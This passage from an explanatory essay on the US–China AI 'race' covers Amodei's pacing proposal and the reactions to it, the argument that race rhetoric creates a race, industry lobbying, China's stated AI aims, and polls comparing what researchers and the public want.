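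Private documents are imperfect evidence too, partly because lawyers on each side chose what to publish. Altman wrote his 2015 email to one very rich man who already feared Google. In 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Brockman's diary is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, since he wrote it for himself.

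### How governments answered the call for pacing

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, since "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government called the proposal part of a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, in a passage that Alberto quotes.

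Amodei hadn't offered an even-handed agreement, so the Chinese reaction doesn't show that Beijing would refuse one. His essay called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei also wanted tighter limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which he thought could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In May, Anthropic had published an argument that democracies must stay ahead. Amodei may be right about all this, but a government has little reason to hold back when a rival proposes restraint while also seeking a larger lead.

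Amodei expects a broad agreement on speed to be very difficult, because the temptation to break it would be so large. He thinks any deal would need strong verification, or would have to be narrow enough (a ban on certain dangerous uses, for example) that cheating couldn't bring a decisive military advantage. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.

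### Talk of a race as a cause of one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who think they are in a race have a reason to skip precautions and avoid talking to the other side. They may then start a real race, which would be dangerous whoever won. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated the warning and added that the language of fierce competition makes AI research look less like a shared global project.

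American companies and politicians have used such language mostly to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's plans for AI, and used the contest to justify measures ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules.

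In the debate over chip exports, Nvidia and Anthropic both start from the need to beat China, and each arrives at the policy that suits its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, says that America must keep the best chips from China. Both may be sincere, but at least one of them is wrong about how to beat China.

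Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules campaigners have proposed would affect the race by only 1% or 2%, reducing a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If the estimate is roughly right, competition with China is a poor reason to reject those rules, though it could still be a good reason to reject a long pause.

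### Is China racing for the same thing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, concluding in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap is a similar case.

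Most of the evidence from 2026 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Chinese government's stated aims. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the most ambitious, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

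These sources are less independent than they look, since Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. A public plan would also be unlikely to mention a secret weapons programme. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. China has also been short of advanced chips, so nobody can tell how much of its restraint is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on ever-larger models wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer chips and less money. This implies that they might behave differently if they had more of both.

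American policy is also hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world would be unlikely to do this. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Under that definition, the two countries are competing for customers, and China is clearly a serious competitor. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026.

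A contest for customers, unlike a race to artificial general intelligence, has no finishing line, so a country that pauses at the frontier can catch up later. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this distinction in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. But if America paused for long enough, a Chinese company six to 12 months behind would overtake it, whether or not the company was aiming for superintelligence. That would take longer if the company relied on copying American methods, because there would be fewer new ones to copy.

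### What researchers and the public want

Surveys reach people who have no company to defend. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change of speed affected all projects equally. This assumption removes the fear of being overtaken, which makes the question the most useful one for separating competition from other causes. The table compares the answers with those from two American polls. YouGov ran the first for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and Gallup ran the second with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead of China.

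| Who answered | When | The choice | For going slower | For going faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Slower, current or faster progress for all projects | 35% | 38% |
| 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% | 8% |
| About 3,100 US adults | Spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |

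The other 27% of the researchers preferred the current speed, so nearly two-thirds didn't want a slowdown even if everyone had to join it. They can't have been wishing for an agreement that rivals wouldn't sign. They thought either that the danger was small or that the benefits were worth it. The survey is old, though, and many may have changed their minds since, as Amodei did. It also covered people who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom don't work at frontier companies.

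The public was much keener to slow down. Wording explains some of the difference, since voters in the first poll didn't have to consider the downsides of a slowdown, and the second poll asked about safety rules as well as speed. But researchers are also more optimistic in general. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more or because their careers make optimism attractive, and the polls don't show which.

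Most Americans wanted caution, but AI development sped up. This counts against the idea, which the Consilience Project's account might suggest, that AI companies are simply carrying out the wishes of a society that loves progress. If bias is driving the race, it is mainly the decision-makers' bias.

The gap between public opinion and policy fits both the competition and the profit explanations. In the competition explanation, American voters can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, and their leaders give this as a reason not to restrain the American ones. In the profit explanation, a few people with a lot to gain can outspend millions who each care a little. A political fund backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. The polls are weaker evidence about lock-in, because people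 can want development to slow down and still depend on the AI they already use.

Voters may also not feel strongly enough about AI for their opinion to matter. It is easy to tell a pollster that AI development should slow down, and few people have so far had to choose between a candidate who agrees with them about AI and one who agrees with them about taxes.
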